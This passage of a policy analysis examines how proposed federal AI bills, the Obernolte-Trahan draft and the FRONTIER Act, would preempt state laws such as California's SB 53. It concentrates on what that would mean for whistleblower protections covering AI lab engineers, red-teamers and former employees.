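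Opponents reply that Congress has passed none of these laws, while the states have passed several. Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* calls the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating". Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI also opposed it. They had reason to worry, because the draft's audits would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, and an industry used to having no state rules could then lobby against any new ones.

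For whistleblowers alone, the trade looks fairly good. The draft's protections have no expiry date and would cover product engineers, red-teamers and former employees, whom SB 53 excludes or may exclude. Section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would survive as general laws. It is less clear whether SB 53's whistleblower sections would survive, because they regulate how companies treat employees, not how they develop models, but apply only to frontier developers. Without those sections, covered employees would lose the anonymous internal channel and the right to a quick injunction, neither of which the draft's whistleblower section provides.

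The FRONTIER Act could leave some employees with less protection. According to BillTrack50's summary, it would override state laws that impose new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) is a mixed review of it. If the Act replaced California's duties with equivalent federal ones, an engineer who reported a skipped safety test could still rely on section 1102.5, which covers violations of federal law. If the federal duties applied to fewer companies or required less of them, some of those engineers would no longer be reporting a violation of the law.
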